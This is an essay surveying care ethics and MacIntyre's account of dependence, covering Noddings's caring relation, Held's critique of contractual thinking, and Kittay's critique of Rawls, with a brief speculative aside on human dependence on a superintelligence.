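# Care Ethics and the Virtues of Acknowledged Dependence

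## What do care ethics and MacIntyre say about dependence?

Every human being begins life wholly dependent on other people. Most become dependent again through illness, injury or old age, and some need help with almost everything all their lives. Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that feminist writers have developed since about 1980, starts from these facts. So does the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's 1999 book *Dependent Rational Animals*. Both hold that relying on someone stronger, without being able to give the same help in return, is an ordinary part of human life and not a defect.

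Dependence comes in degrees. The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay (1995) distinguishes a person who could live independently with help in a few areas from one who is dependent in every aspect of her being. Everyone passes through at least one period of this "utter" dependency, she writes, and accident or disease could bring anyone back to it. Customs and prejudices can ease or worsen such dependence, but they don't stop human development and decline.

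Kittay knows lifelong dependence at first hand. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011), she describes her daughter Sesha, who at forty could not speak, read, write or walk without assistance, and who loved music, bathing, good food and company. Laws against discrimination and guarantees of equal opportunity could not make Sesha self-supporting, so a moral theory that covers only people who can support themselves leaves her out.

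### A morality for independent adults

Both traditions reject a picture of morality as an arrangement among independent adults of roughly equal power, who each have their own aims and cooperate on terms that serve everyone's. In *The Ethics of Care*, Virginia Held (2006) finds versions of this picture behind the theories that dominated moral philosophy in the late twentieth century: Kantian ethics, which requires people to act only on principles that everyone could follow; utilitarianism, which requires them to produce the most happiness overall; and contractualism, which bases morality on rules that separate individuals could agree on. Held argues that all three, despite their many disagreements, suit dealings between relative strangers, such as a judge and a defendant or a buyer and a seller, and that all three require an impartiality poorly suited to raising a child.

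Her main objection is that the picture is false. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, imagined men springing up from the earth like mushrooms, already grown. Adults can think and act as if they were independent only because a network of other people lets them. Family ties also usually join people of very unequal power who did not choose one another. A daughter does not choose her parents, but she may well owe them care when they are old. Describing that obligation as a contract would obscure the trust that makes the relationship valuable.

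Held also thinks the picture harms people who absorb it. She cites studies in which economics students, after long exposure to a model of self-interested choice, cooperated less and free-rode more than other students. The objection from fact does not depend on these studies, which are weak support for a charge against moral philosophy. Students who choose economics may already differ from others, and a model for predicting behaviour is not a moral ideal.

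Held and most of her allies want to keep the morality of independent equals. She says that people can agree to treat one another as separate individuals for limited purposes, and that justice and rights should come first in the law. Stephanie Collins, in *Care Ethics*, likewise presents care ethics as an account of important parts of morality that other theories have neglected. Duties to keep promises and leave other people alone remain in force alongside it.

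MacIntyre makes a similar complaint about a much longer stretch of moral philosophy, from Plato to G. E. Moore at the start of the twentieth century. In the opening passage of his book, which Patheos' *MacIntyre's Revelatory Argument About Disability* (2015) quotes at length, he observes that people owe their survival mostly to others, yet moral philosophers have, with rare exceptions, mentioned this only in passing. When they discuss sick or injured people, it is almost always as possible objects of benevolence, and the helpers seem never to be ill themselves. Readers thus learn to think of "the disabled" as a separate class, "them" and not "us", even though they have been in that condition themselves and may well be again.

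The complaint is about standpoint more than kindness. A philosopher can recommend great generosity to the sick and still write as though no reader would ever need it. MacIntyre criticises even Aristotle, his own favourite. Church Life Journal notes that he finds something absurd in Aristotle's ideal of the great-souled man, who is happy to forget the benefits he has received.

It is debatable whether MacIntyre's own philosophy serves the vulnerable any better. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2002) begins *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability* with the widows of Kabul, whose bakeries the Taliban shut down in August 2000, and asks what MacIntyre could offer them. He denies that natural or human rights exist, and she doubts that anything he puts in their place could protect people equally well. Her criticism of his remedy does not challenge his description of the neglect.

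### How care ethics began

Held dates the beginning of care ethics to the philosopher Sara Ruddick's 1980 essay "Maternal Thinking". Until then philosophers had written almost nothing about mothering, and tended to regard it as a natural process, like animals raising their young. Ruddick described it as a practice that requires thought and has its own aims: to keep a particular child alive, to help it grow, and to bring up a person whom others can accept. She held that mothers' feelings towards their children are mixed and often hostile, and that the standard for mothering is commitment to those aims, whatever the mother's mood. The characteristic virtues of the practice include humility, which can degenerate into self-effacement, and resilient good humour, which can degenerate into denial.

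Two years later the psychologist Carol Gilligan published *In a Different Voice*, which made the approach widely known. Gilligan had worked at Harvard with Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that people mature morally by stages, towards a firmer grasp of universal principles. Girls scored lower than boys on his scale. Gilligan pointed out that Kohlberg had based the stages on studies of boys alone, so a low score might reflect a different way of thinking rather than a less developed one.

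Gilligan's best-known illustration is the Heinz dilemma, in which Heinz must decide whether to steal an overpriced drug that he cannot afford and that would save his sick wife. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* summarises the answers of two children, Jake and Amy. Jake treats the case like a maths problem. He reasons that Heinz should steal the drug because life outranks property, and that any reasonable person would agree. Amy says Heinz should not steal it, because he might go to prison and then his wife would be in trouble again. She thinks it would be better to explain matters to the druggist, who would surely help once he understood. Jake's answer looks more mature on a scale that puts universal principles at the top, but Gilligan thought Amy understood the problem differently. Amy saw the dilemma as "a narrative of relationships that extends over time", in a phrase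 that Collins quotes, and the task as repairing those relationships.

A fair reply is that Amy avoids the hard part, since the dilemma arises only if the druggist refuses to compromise. Gilligan's evidence about the sexes has not held up very well either. Held reports that some researchers found no clear difference between men and women of similar education and occupation, and that African men showed some of the tendencies Gilligan had found in women. Gilligan herself described the difference as one of theme, not gender, though she also wrote that a focus on care would virtually disappear from her research if the women were excluded. Philosophers kept the idea of two perspectives on the same problem, one focused on finding the just rule and the other on the needs and ties of the people involved. Gilligan compared them to the drawing that can be seen as a vase or as two faces. The idea can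 be sound even if men and women use both perspectives equally often.

In 1984 Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, published *Caring*, which describes a caring encounter from the inside. She called the carer the "one-caring" and the person receiving care the "cared-for". Later writers asked what such encounters require of the society around them. Joan Tronto, a political theorist, examined who does the caring work and who avoids it. She coined the phrase "privileged irresponsibility" for the position of people who can pay others to provide care and take no responsibility for its quality. Kittay argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that leading theories of justice, especially John Rawls's, leave out both dependent people and those who look after them. Held extended the argument to markets, law and relations between states.

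### MacIntyre's route

MacIntyre came to dependence from another direction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he was born in Glasgow in 1929 and moved over his career from Marxism to Catholicism and from Aristotle to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. He was already famous for *After Virtue* (1981), which argued that modern moral debate uses fragments of older moral systems that no longer fit together, when he gave the 1997 lectures that grew into *Dependent Rational Animals*. A review of the book lists the two questions he set himself: why it matters what humans share with other intelligent animals, and why moral philosophers should attend to vulnerability and disability.

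The questions belong together because of MacIntyre's view of human nature. According to Elizabeth Schiltz (2006), in *West, Macintyre, and Wojtyla*, he draws on Aristotle and Aquinas to argue that people are entirely animal, with no separate human nature on top of an animal one. On this view, a vulnerable animal acquires reason slowly, with the help of others, and can lose it again. Needing help is therefore a normal part of a rational being's life. His book is mainly about the virtues that such a life requires of those who give help and those who receive it.

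MacIntyre developed his ideas separately from care ethics, but the two are connected. Schiltz notes that he acknowledged a debt to feminist writers. Held credits his revival of virtue ethics with helping feminist critics get a hearing, and Kittay ends her 2011 article with his phrase about the virtues of acknowledged dependence. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Understanding Dependency in the Work of Eva Feder Kittay and Alasdair MacIntyre*, traces the deeper differences between Kittay and MacIntyre to a disagreement about liberalism. Kittay wants to reform it and asks governments to financially support people who do care work, while MacIntyre distrusts the liberal state and looks to mid-sized communities instead. Held would be uneasy with that answer, because she writes that virtually all traditional communities are patriarchal and that women have done most of the caring in them on terms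 set by men.

### Four meanings of "care"

Some disagreements among these writers arise because they use "care" to mean different things. Kittay describes care as a labour, an attitude and a virtue. Held adds that it is above all a kind of relation.

As labour, care is the work of looking after someone in need, such as feeding, washing, lifting and keeping watch. The political theorist Diemut Bubeck defines it strictly, as meeting face to face a need that the other person could not possibly meet alone. By this definition, cooking for a small child is care, but cooking for a husband who could cook for himself is a service. Tronto and Berenice Fisher defined care much more broadly, as everything people do to maintain and repair their world. Held objects that this would include house construction and much retail trade.

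Care as an attitude means concern for another person's good and openness to what that person needs. Bubeck thinks the work of meeting those needs can count as care without any emotional bond. Held replies with the example of a carer who feeds and hugs a child while secretly wishing it dead. Even if the child never finds out, she says, something of moral importance is missing. Kittay objects on more practical grounds that an inattentive carer will often fail to understand what is needed, so the work will suffer.

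As a virtue, care is steadier than an attitude. It is a settled disposition to turn from one's own situation to that of the person in need, and it can extend to strangers. Some philosophers, including Michael Slote, base a whole moral theory on this virtue. Held resists this because focusing on the good character of individuals can obscure both the work of caring and what happens between two people. The last element of care is this relation between people. Ruddick illustrates it with a father who brings his small child to a day-care centre and the worker who takes the child from him. Both may hug and reassure the child in the same way, but the father does so because of his relationship with the child, whereas the worker probably has a relationship with the child because of the job.

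### When the need runs mostly one way

In asymmetric dependence, one party needs the other far more than the other needs them. This differs from the ordinary dependence of a modern economy. Nearly everyone depends on farmers, as Kittay remarks, but most people never meet one; they pay a shop, and the exchange leaves both sides as independent as before. Someone who needs help to wash and dress has to live alongside the helper, who controls small details of the day that most people share only with those closest to them. Because the need is unequal, the helper tends to have more power.

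Reciprocity means giving something back for what one has received. The return may be equal, like the repayment of a loan, or in proportion to what a person is able to give. It may also go to a third person, as when a woman raises her children with the care her parents gave her. Collins writes that care ethicists think other theories put too much weight on tit-for-tat reciprocity. They need not reject the looser kinds. Kittay says that Sesha reciprocates, "but not in the same coin", by giving joy and love. Friendship based on reciprocity requires more than this, since each friend must wish the other well, know that the goodwill is mutual, and have something of value to give.

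A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Held, Kittay and MacIntyre were writing about human beings, and applying their ideas to such a machine goes beyond anything they argue in these works. But a remark by the philosopher Annette Baier, which Kittay quotes, offers a starting point. Baier wrote that pretending everyone is equal may protect the weak, but it also hides the question of how people should relate to "our superiors or our inferiors in power". Her examples were children, the ill and the dying, so the inferiors got most of the attention.

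A superintelligence would make human beings the dependent party. Among people, dependence usually ends or shifts from one person to another, as children grow up and nurses grow old and need nurses. Even where it lasts a lifetime, as it does for Sesha, the carers were once infants themselves and could become disabled at any time. A superintelligence would never have been an infant, and it might eventually need no human help. If people became permanently weaker than a superintelligence, what would a good relationship with it be?

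## How does a caring relation work, according to Noddings?

In *Caring*, Noddings (1984) argues that both parties must contribute to a caring relation. The carer pays attention, wants to help and usually does something, and the cared-for responds. Noddings writes "she" for the carer and "he" for the cared-for, though each may be of either sex.

One of Noddings's first examples is a Mr Smith, who pays his elderly mother's nursing home bills but never visits, writes or telephones. If he says that he cares, most people will doubt it. But no rule about what caring people do would settle every case. A man whose lover falls ill may care about her and still stay away because his visit would cause her trouble. An observer can't see what matters most, so Noddings describes caring as the carer experiences it.

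### From attention to action

Caring starts with engrossment, which is full attention to the cared-for as that person is. Noddings distinguishes it from empathy in the dictionary sense of projecting one's own personality into someone else. In her example of projection, a teacher who loves mathematics decides that a pupil who hates it will be fine once he learns to love it too. An engrossed teacher would try to see the subject as he does, as bleak, confusing and boring, and wonder what could induce anyone to study it. They would struggle with it together, and she would not be disappointed if he never came to like it.

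Engrossment need not be intense, and it doesn't depend on existing affection. Noddings imagines having lunch with a colleague she has never much respected. He begins to talk unguardedly about how the wartime navy treated him, and for a moment she sees the scene with him. Her opinion of his work stays the same, but she is now prepared to care for him. Engrossment may last a few minutes with a stranded motorist, while with one's own child it lasts a lifetime, though it can lie dormant for long stretches.

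Noddings responds to the question of how a carer knows she has understood by saying that engrossment is a matter of feeling, not knowledge. She compares it to a pain in the mouth, which a person can't be wrong about feeling even if she wrongly blames a tooth. This doesn't quite answer the question, because a carer who is right about her own feeling can still be wrong that the other person shares it. Noddings admits that such failures happen. A carer who can't detect them from her own feeling has good reason to watch how the cared-for responds.

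Once the carer has taken in the other person's situation, she undergoes motivational displacement, in which her energy turns from her own projects to his. She feels that she must do something, much as she would if the trouble were her own. She still keeps her own judgement. Noddings says the energy flows towards the other person and perhaps, but not necessarily, towards his aims. A parent can refuse a child an ice cream before dinner, and a professor can refuse to support a student's experiment that would deceive its subjects.

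The act of caring requires ordinary practical reasoning, since an ignorant or impulsive carer can do harm. To work out what to do, the carer has to treat the person's situation as a problem. Noddings worries that the carer may start caring about the problem instead of the person, so the carer must turn her attention back to the person before that happens. Groups and institutions are especially prone to this shift. "I must do something" becomes "Something must be done", and whoever gets the job may never have felt the impulse to act.

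Noddings offers observers two imperfect signs of care. The first is that the carer's action helped, or had a reasonable chance of helping. The second is that her conduct varies with the person and does not follow a fixed rule. A woman who takes every stray animal to a shelter where most of them die does not show the second sign. But variation is a poor sign of care in some kinds of work, since a nurse does not care less because she washes her hands the same way before seeing each patient.

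### What the cared-for gives back

Noddings describes a mother whose two children sometimes come home late for dinner. One sees her worry, apologises and eagerly tells her what he enjoyed that afternoon. The other apologises and explains about the traffic. Both are polite, but the mother warms more to the first child. His response makes it easier to care for him because she knows what he hopes for and can support it.

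Noddings also gives a formal definition. W and X stand in a caring relation if and only if:

1. W cares for X, and
2. X recognises that W cares for X.

"Cares" here means that W is engrossed in X and that her motives have shifted towards him. "Recognises" means that X receives the caring honestly, without hiding from it or denying it. He needn't thank anyone or put it into words. A pupil, for example, may respond by throwing himself into his work. Noddings adds no further conditions, so W needn't know that X recognises her care. The caring is mutual if the definition still holds when W and X change places.

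Noddings calls the response of the cared-for "genuine reciprocity", though he repays nothing in kind. An infant can't take up his mother's projects, and a pupil who concentrated on his teacher's projects would learn less. Noddings borrows an example from the educator John Holt, in which a girl gives the wrong fraction in answer to a question about coloured rods. The girl sees the teacher hesitate and turns the fraction upside down while staring at the teacher instead of the rods, so she gets the right answer without learning any mathematics.

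The cared-for can give the carer his openness, pleasure and growth. Noddings counts this as reciprocity because only he can supply it and because it sustains her. Without it, she tends to become worried and tired as her attention turns back to herself. She can't demand it, though, because she wants him to be free.

This is a very broad use of the word "reciprocity". A gardener is encouraged by a rose that grows well, but the rose gives nothing back. An infant's smile is different because it is a response to his mother's face. Noddings's use of the word is therefore easier to defend when the cared-for responds to the carer than when he merely thrives.

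### An infant, a coma patient and a pupil

The infant is the easiest case. Noddings, in *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, says that infants contribute substantially to the relation by smiling, wriggling and reaching out, although nobody gives them moral credit for it. The mother cares, the infant receives her care, and the relation is complete. The only difficulty is the word "recognises" in the definition, because a newborn has no idea what care is and so can't judge that his mother cares. The definition fits him only if recognition includes responding to her warmth.

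Noddings thinks infants pick up the attitude itself. She cites studies in which accepting and rejecting parents differed little in how they brought up their children, yet the children behaved differently. That fits her view, but it would also fit the reverse explanation, that some children are harder to accept.

Suppose a nurse washes and turns a patient in a coma, and talks to him while she works. She is engrossed in him and wants him to do well, so she cares. As far as anyone can tell, he receives none of her care, so by Noddings's definition they do not have a caring relation. The caring is, in her phrase, "only partly actualized". The nurse is not at fault, since she can do nothing about it. If he wakes and learns what she did, he may recognise her care then, which would still count because the definition sets no time limit.

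A harder case is a pupil whose teacher keeps him after class to go over his mistakes. He needs the help and his work improves, but he is convinced that she is picking on him. The teacher cares, but they still lack a caring relation. Noddings accepts this result reluctantly. She writes that the carer will want to say that something is wrong with the person cared for, but an onlooker would have to report that something is missing between them.

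The pupil could be wrong about his teacher, but he could also have noticed that she is more interested in her exam results than in him. Noddings describes parents who asked a school to move their daughter up a grade because she had read far ahead of her class during a long illness. The staff smiled, said "We understand", and remarked that professional parents always push their children. They may well have thought they were being caring. Under the recognition condition, carers can't decide alone whether they are caring, but a suspicious pupil can deny a good teacher the relation she hoped for.

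### Does care have to succeed?

For Noddings, a carer whom nobody recognises still cares. Kittay goes further and holds that actions the other person does not take up as care "are not yet care". Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, explains Kittay's argument through the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between words that name tasks, such as "search" and "treat", and words that name achievements, such as "find" and "cure". A person can search all day and find nothing. Kittay thinks that "care", in its full moral sense, names an achievement.

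Kittay gives the example of someone who waters a plant from a nearby glass of clear liquid, which turns out to be vinegar. The plant dies, and Kittay thinks most people would agree that the person's good intentions did not amount to care. She softens the claim by adding that someone whose effort fails only because the other does not take it up may deserve praise for altruism or good-heartedness, but not as a carer.

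The example supports Kittay's view that care must do some good, but not her view that the cared-for must recognise it. The plant died because vinegar harms plants, not because it failed to appreciate the gesture. Bennett adds that people differ from plants because, as Kittay herself says, a person may see that someone is sincerely trying to help, know that the help will fail, and still benefit from the wish behind it. So people can recognise care that doesn't bring the intended benefit, and can also benefit from care they don't recognise.

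Bennett first objects that the recognition condition is vague. Noddings accepts open acknowledgement, energetic work or a general glow of well-being as a response, and it is hard to say what she would exclude. Responses can also mislead the carer. Noddings describes a person who feels no care from the other but responds generously as though he did, which she calls "ethical heroism". She also describes a self-centred person who shares all his triumphs but hardly notices the carer. If a carer can't tell such people from those who really feel her care, their responses are a poor guide to how well she is doing.

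Bennett also thinks that Noddings and Kittay confuse care with good care. People care for one another well, badly and indifferently, and a definition that allows only "care" or "not care" leaves no room for these differences. Some help also succeeds without the recipient recognising it. Doctors can cure a coma patient's pneumonia while he remains in the coma. Bennett uses this case against Kittay's comparison of caring with curing, since a cure does not depend on the patient's awareness. Much nursing doesn't depend on it either. For example, turning the patient helps prevent bedsores whether or not he knows it happened.

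Bennett proposes instead that care comes in degrees. An action would count as care once it passed some threshold of suitability to the situation. Above that threshold would be good care and, at the top, optimal care, the best possible in the circumstances. The response of the cared-for would still matter, but it would not decide whether care had taken place. Bennett does not say how to measure the degrees, and he admits that the threshold is easier to find in nursing than in parenting, so his account is also vague, though about a different point.

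Noddings also has a more direct reply to Bennett, who attributes to her the claim that A has cared for B if and only if B recognises A's actions as caring. That is close to Kittay's view, but Noddings was defining a caring *relation*, and her first condition already allows W, the carer, to care for X even if X doesn't see it as care. In her later article, Noddings says that there is no caring relation without acknowledgement, but that the carer can still get credit for trying.

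Noddings can also accept that caring comes in degrees. Engrossment may be deeper or shallower, and *Caring* already mentions "half-caring" relations. Bennett is right that she is vague about the cared-for's response and that carers can misread it. Carers should therefore treat the response as fallible evidence of how well they are doing, though a caring relation can still need it.

### When caring does not come easily

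Most of these examples involve people who already want to help, which Noddings calls natural caring. A parent who gets up for a crying baby usually needs no sense of duty, because "I must" and "I want" are the same. Ethical caring begins when they differ, such as when the carer is tired or the other person is unpleasant or a stranger, and the impulse to help is so faint that she could easily ignore it.

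At this point, Noddings says, the carer can remember times when other people cared for her and when she cared well for them, and she knows that those times were good. These memories give her a picture of herself at her best, which Noddings calls the ethical ideal, and she helps because she wants to live up to it. The picture has to be realistic. A woman who has been jealous can't aspire to have never been jealous, but she can try not to be jealous again.

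Noddings agrees with Kant that acting from duty differs from acting from love, but she does not rank duty higher. Ethical caring depends on natural caring and tries to restore it. Noddings also responds to the suspicion that someone who cares ethically is really looking after her own self-image. She replies that people would not have an ideal of themselves as caring if they had not first cared for others.

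A person with few good memories of care has less to draw on. Noddings points out that everyone who survives infancy has received some care, which is true if care means feeding and washing. But by her own account, someone can feed and wash a baby grudgingly without really caring for him, so survival doesn't guarantee the kind of memory her theory depends on.

### How far the obligation reaches

Even a person with a strong ideal can't care for everyone. Noddings therefore separates caring-for, the direct engagement described so far, from caring-about, by which she meant in 1984 little more than a readiness to care for whoever came along. She distrusted caring-about because it easily becomes talk without action.

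Noddings limits the obligation to care by the possibility of a response. A carer must care for someone she already has a relation with, or someone who has addressed her and could respond to her care. When claims compete, those with more potential for a growing response come first. The carer has no duty to care where no response can reach her, so Noddings concludes, "I am not obliged to care for starving children in Africa". Their response could reach her only if she abandoned the people she is already bound to care for. She may still choose to help.

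This explains why sending food to a distant child does not create a caring relation, but not why the child has no claim to the food. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Tronto and the political theorist Fiona Robinson criticised Noddings for putting nearby people first. They worried that well-off carers would never have to ask why living standards differ so much between countries. Other critics feared that an ethic of close relationships would allow favouritism towards family and friends.

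Noddings revised her position in *Starting at Home* (2002). She accepted a stronger obligation to care about distant people and came to see caring-about as a motive for justice, though she still denied that anyone could care for them all. In *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring* she explains how caring-about connects to caring-for. Someone who gives money for hungry children in Darfur trusts an organisation to care for them directly. The money may go astray, or the children may need something else more.

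Noddings rejects the philosopher Peter Singer's rule that people in affluent societies do serious wrong if they give less than 1 per cent of their income to relieve the worst poverty. She says families face too many unpredictable demands, such as an operation for the dog. She would prefer nations to take on this duty and says many people would willingly pay an extra 1 per cent in tax. Her position gives distant people a better claim than *Caring* did, but it leaves unclear what a citizen owes them if her government does nothing.

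### What may the carer ask for?

The philosopher Sarah Lucia Hoagland thought Noddings had started from the wrong relationship. Mazzocco, in *Reading Summary*, reports her objection that the bond between mother and child is "a fundamentally unequal relationship". People are supposed to outgrow their dependence on mothers, teachers and therapists, so Hoagland did not think these ties should be the model for morality. She also challenged the control Noddings allows the carer. The inequality is hard on the carer too, because she puts her own projects aside for someone who has no obligation to attend to them, and she has no claims of her own.

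*Caring* itself supports this complaint. The carer can't demand a response. Noddings writes that once the cared-for has to consider the carer's needs, he becomes a carer himself, or an ethical hero, or starts to live inauthentically. Noddings would answer that the roles are not fixed. In her later article, she says that people in mature relationships regularly change places. That is a good reply for friends and married couples, but it doesn't help the mother of a child who will never be able to take a turn as the carer.

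Noddings also insists that the carer may look after herself. She imagines a woman who grows impatient and full of self-pity while caring for her old father, who is rude, ungrateful and dirty. This woman may free herself as far as she must to go on caring, even minimally. Noddings says that a carer needs no special justification for looking after herself, but then gives one, which is that without support she may be lost as a carer. On this reasoning, the daughter may rest because rest will help her care for her father. Hoagland could reply that she is entitled to rest anyway, because she is tired and her life is her own.

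## How do Held and Kittay extend care from the family to society?

In Noddings's example, a daughter has to look after her rude old father without anyone to support her. Noddings considers what the daughter may do for herself, while Held and Kittay consider the rest of society. Held asks how people would think about society if their model of a human relation were a parent and child instead of a buyer and seller. Kittay asks what the people who benefit from a carer's work owe her.

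### The mothering person and the child

Held opens *Non-contractual Society* (1987) by claiming that contemporary society is "in the grip of contractual thinking". This thinking centres on "economic man", who is independent, pursues his own interests and deals with other people when the terms suit him. Held finds versions of him in the social contract theories of Hobbes and Locke, Adam Smith's economics and much recent political philosophy.

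Held's thought experiment replaces him with a "mothering person" and a child. The mothering person can be a man, since Held says men can do every part of the work except breastfeeding. She takes it as a sign of injustice that "fathering" a child has usually meant no more than begetting one.

If this pair is the model, obligations don't have to begin with an agreement. Children don't choose their parents, and Held points out that people also don't choose the sex, class, nation or religion they are born into, though these ties shape their lives and what others expect of them. Anyone who traces every obligation to consent has to treat such ties as exceptions or pretend that people consented to them.

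Unequal power becomes normal too. Two independent adults can often do right by each other simply by not interfering, but an infant left alone will die. Privacy also looks different, because economic man starts out alone and lets others in by agreement, while a mother starts out surrounded by demands and has to find time to herself.

The greatest change is in the purpose of power. Economic man uses any advantage to get better terms. A mothering person has far more power over a child than most employers have over their staff. When things go well, she uses it to make the child stronger and less dependent on her. Held objects to calling this work mere "reproduction" because raising a child does more than continue the species. It creates a new person who may understand more and live better than the people who raised her.

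A defender of economic man could say that parents raise children as an investment in their own old age. In a note to her essay, Held quotes the gerontologist Elaine Brody, who reported that in survey after survey, 80 to 90 per cent of old people said they didn't want to be a burden on their children. The surveys don't prove that parents expect nothing, since people can say this and still hope for help. But it is an odd thing to say for someone who raised children in order to be looked after in old age.

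The model is limited because most citizens are adults, and a government that treated them as its children would be intolerable. Held's experiment is more useful for correcting the idea that bargaining is the basic human relation than for deciding how to run a country.

Another objection is that families may be unfit to serve as a model at all. Held developed the idea at length in *Feminist Morality* (1993), and a review essay on the book, *Feminist Inquiry and the Transformation of the "Public" Sphere* (1996), objects that public demands shape, and often distort, private life. Mann describes this in *Towards a Postpatriarchal Family*, arguing that contractual thinking colonised family relations, including the one between mother and child, as large numbers of women took jobs. If the family has already taken on the market's way of thinking, reformers can't simply use it as a model for changing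 the market.

### A practice and a value

Held can accept much of this, because she never proposed to copy families as they are. She calls care both a practice and a value, and she needs the value to criticise the practice.

Held uses woodcutting to illustrate what a practice is. Hacking clumsily at a tree is work, but work becomes a practice when it includes standards for doing it well. Care includes many such practices, and Held mentions dressing a wound, mending mistrust between colleagues and arranging food aid for distant families. The labour differs greatly, but each practice requires noticing what somebody needs and responding to it.

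Existing standards may be bad, however. Courts are practices of justice, and people use the value of justice to say that a particular court is unjust. Held wants people to use the value of care to criticize nurseries, hospitals and homes in the same way. She notes that centuries of theory helped legal systems develop from revenge and "an eye for an eye", whereas mothering and nursing changed just as much with hardly any theory.

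Held uses welfare payments to show what care adds to justice. She imagines a programme that pays poor people everything justice requires, but so grudgingly that claiming the money is humiliating, which makes it fair but callous. A caring programme would also check how recipients were doing and offer the services or jobs they needed. She remarks that American welfare has often been grudging while also paying less than justice requires.

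This is also why Held doesn't think it is enough to call care a virtue. The philosopher Lawrence Blum groups care with compassion, kindness and generosity as altruistic dispositions of individuals. But altruism makes most sense where one person's gain is another's loss, and Held thinks that carer and cared-for, at their best, share an interest in how both fare. Good dispositions don't guarantee a good relation either. A generous mother and her generous adult son can exhaust each other if both insist on helping and neither will accept help. A virtue ethicist could reply that accepting help well is itself a virtue, and MacIntyre says something similar. It is harder to answer Held's other reason, that praise for a caring character can hide the work of caring.

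### Does justice depend on care?

Held treats care and justice as separate values because they direct attention to different things. Justice concerns fairness, equality and rights, while care concerns trust, need and the state of a relationship. Most activities require both, in different proportions. Child care workers should put the children's development first, but they must not discriminate among the children. Legislators who divide police funds among towns should put fairness first and send more to places with worse crime, but they should also be concerned for the victims.

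Held thinks care is more fundamental than justice. She writes that families have historically had little justice, yet care and life went on in them. Justice, however, cannot exist without care, because without care no child would survive and there would be nobody to treat justly.

As it stands, this argument proves less than Held wants. Justice is also impossible without food, but that doesn't make food a deeper value than justice. A child can also survive on feeding and washing from someone who secretly wishes it dead, which Held herself regards as morally deficient care.

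Her second argument is better. A right protects people only if enough others mind when someone violates it. Before citizens can agree on fair rules, they must also see one another as members of the same society, and Held doubts that self-interest or reason alone leads them to do so. She thinks it takes a form of care that is much weaker than family affection but of the same kind. A critic could say that a sense of fairness would be enough. Held would presumably reply that people get their sense of fairness from having been cared for.

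The claim that care can do without justice is more doubtful. Bubeck, who also writes about care as labour, argues that a carer with limited time and several people to look after must decide how much each gets, so questions of justice arise within care. And when care "went on" in unjust families, it was largely to the detriment of the women who provided it. Held does not deny this. She says equitable caring is fairer, though not necessarily better. Kittay does not separate fairness from good care as sharply, because she thinks treating the carer unfairly endangers the care.

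### The charge and the dependency worker

In 1996 the United States Congress ended Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a programme that had guaranteed poor mothers a basic income for sixty years. Politicians had complained for years about women who depended on welfare. Kittay (1997), in *Women, Welfare, and a Public Ethic of Care*, answers that, as the programme's name implied, these women were dependent because they had dependent children.

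Infancy, illness, disability and old age produce what Kittay calls inevitable dependency. No reform could abolish it, whereas a lady's dependence on her maid comes from the way a society arranges its work. Kittay calls the inevitably dependent person the "charge" and whoever looks after them, paid or unpaid, the "dependency worker". The second term marks this care as work and leaves open whether a woman or a man does it.

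The work then makes the worker dependent too. A woman who spends her day caring for a baby can't spend it earning wages, so she needs someone else to provide for them both. Kittay calls this second dependency derivative because it comes from her situation, not from any incapacity of her own. It also weakens her in any dispute with the provider. If he stops paying, her charge suffers too, and she is bound to the charge by duty and usually by love. Kittay borrows the economist Amartya Sen's term "cooperative conflict" for such a relation, in which both sides gain from cooperating, but the weaker party learns not to complain because she would lose far more if the cooperation broke down.

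Kittay finds three faults in the household with one earner and one carer, which many people regard as the natural solution. These faults remain even if the couple ignore traditional sex roles. First, the household isn't self-sufficient, since the earner depends on an employer, and the employer on markets and interest rates. Second, one wage is often too little. In the American figures she cites from 1994, 12 per cent of poor families had a member who worked full time all year. Third, the arrangement is unjust to the carer because it makes her depend on the earner's goodwill.

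### What Rawls leaves out

Kittay wanted to know why a theory of justice would overlook all this, so she examined the strongest one she knew, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls argues that people who didn't know their own place in society, their talents or their aims would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows inequalities of wealth and position only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst-off. Because these people might turn out to be anyone, it seems they would protect the weak.

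In *Love's Labor*, Kittay objects to how Rawls describes the citizens for whom these people choose. The University of Waterloo's *9.a.1. Kittay’s critique of Rawls*, a lecture on the book, summarizes her general charge as being that the theory would suit a world of working-age adults who were never ill or disabled. Her case has several parts, and the section headings of *Love's Labor* follow Rawls's phrases.

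Rawls supposes that all citizens are "fully cooperating members of society" over a complete life. He knows this is untrue and calls it an idealisation, a simple case to solve before the hard ones. Kittay replies that a theory must include dependency from the start. Everyone spends years as a child, so nobody cooperates fully for a complete life, and a theorist who settles the terms of cooperation before considering dependency will settle them among people who have no children to care for.

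Rawls also describes free citizens as "self-originating sources of valid claims", meaning that their claims count simply because they make them, whatever duties they have to others. This does not fit a mother who asks for a hospital bed for her son. She makes the claim, but it originates in his need. Rawls could say that she has made her son's good part of her own, as people do with many other aims. But then his need would matter only because she happened to care about it.

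Rawls holds that a moral person has two powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. Kittay thinks he has missed a third that is just as essential, the ability to give and receive care. The omission matters because Rawls uses the two powers to work out which goods a just society must distribute. These "primary goods" are basic liberties, free choice of occupation, the powers of office, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. They include neither care for people who are dependent nor support for those who look after them. If we leave out both when judging who is worst off, two people with the same income and rights will count as equally well off, even if one of them is up all night with a sick child.

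Kittay's last objection is to Rawls's idea of social cooperation as a fair exchange of benefits and burdens among people who all contribute. A severely disabled person may never contribute in the required sense, so it is unclear why the terms of cooperation should cover her at all. Her carer does contribute, but to someone who can't return the benefit, so the exchange doesn't account for the carer's work either.

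Kittay therefore adds a third principle, which Collins quotes in full, to Rawls's two. Under this principle, people should receive care according to their need and give it according to their capacity. Social institutions should provide carers with the resources and opportunities they need, so that everyone gets adequate attention "in relations that are sustaining". The first half echoes Marx's slogan about abilities and needs. The second half is more distinctive because it makes support for carers part of what justice means.

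### Doulia

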